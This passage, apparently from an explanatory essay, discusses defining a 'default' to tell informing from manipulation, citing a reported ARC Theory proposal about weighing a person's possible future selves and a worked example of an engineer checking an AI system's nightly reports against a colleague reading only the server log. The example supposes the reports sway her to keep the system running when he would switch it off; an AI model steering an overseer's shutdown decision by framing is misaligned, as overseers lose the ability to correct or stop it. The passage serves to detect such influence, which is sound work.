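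A default can also combine many possible futures. One commenter described, with low confidence, a proposal associated with the research group ARC Theory, in which a system acts only if a person's possible future selves would approve overall. Most of those selves would never have seen a super-persuasive advertisement for paperclips. They could find out that seeing it leads to a world full of paperclips, and would vote against showing it. The result depends on how much weight each future gets. For example, one experience might move the person one unit towards preferring cats to dogs, while nothing would move her the other way. Giving equal weight to the futures with and without that experience would shift the combined preference half a unit towards cats. Someone who considered the experience unlikely would give the futures with it less weight and get a smaller shift.

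In everyday cases, people can observe a default instead of imagining it, as researchers do with a control group. The engineer could use the plain server log as her default, in chronological order and without commentary. Each evening she reads the AI system's report and decides whether to leave it running, while her colleague reads only the log and writes down what he would do. Suppose they disagree on 14 of 40 evenings, and each time she leaves the system on when he would have switched it off. The reports may have persuaded her with facts that he missed, or by putting the finished work first. She can check by showing him the missing facts in a plain list. If he changes his mind on most of those evenings, the reports were probably informing her. If he still wants to switch the system off, she should make her decision before reading the reports.
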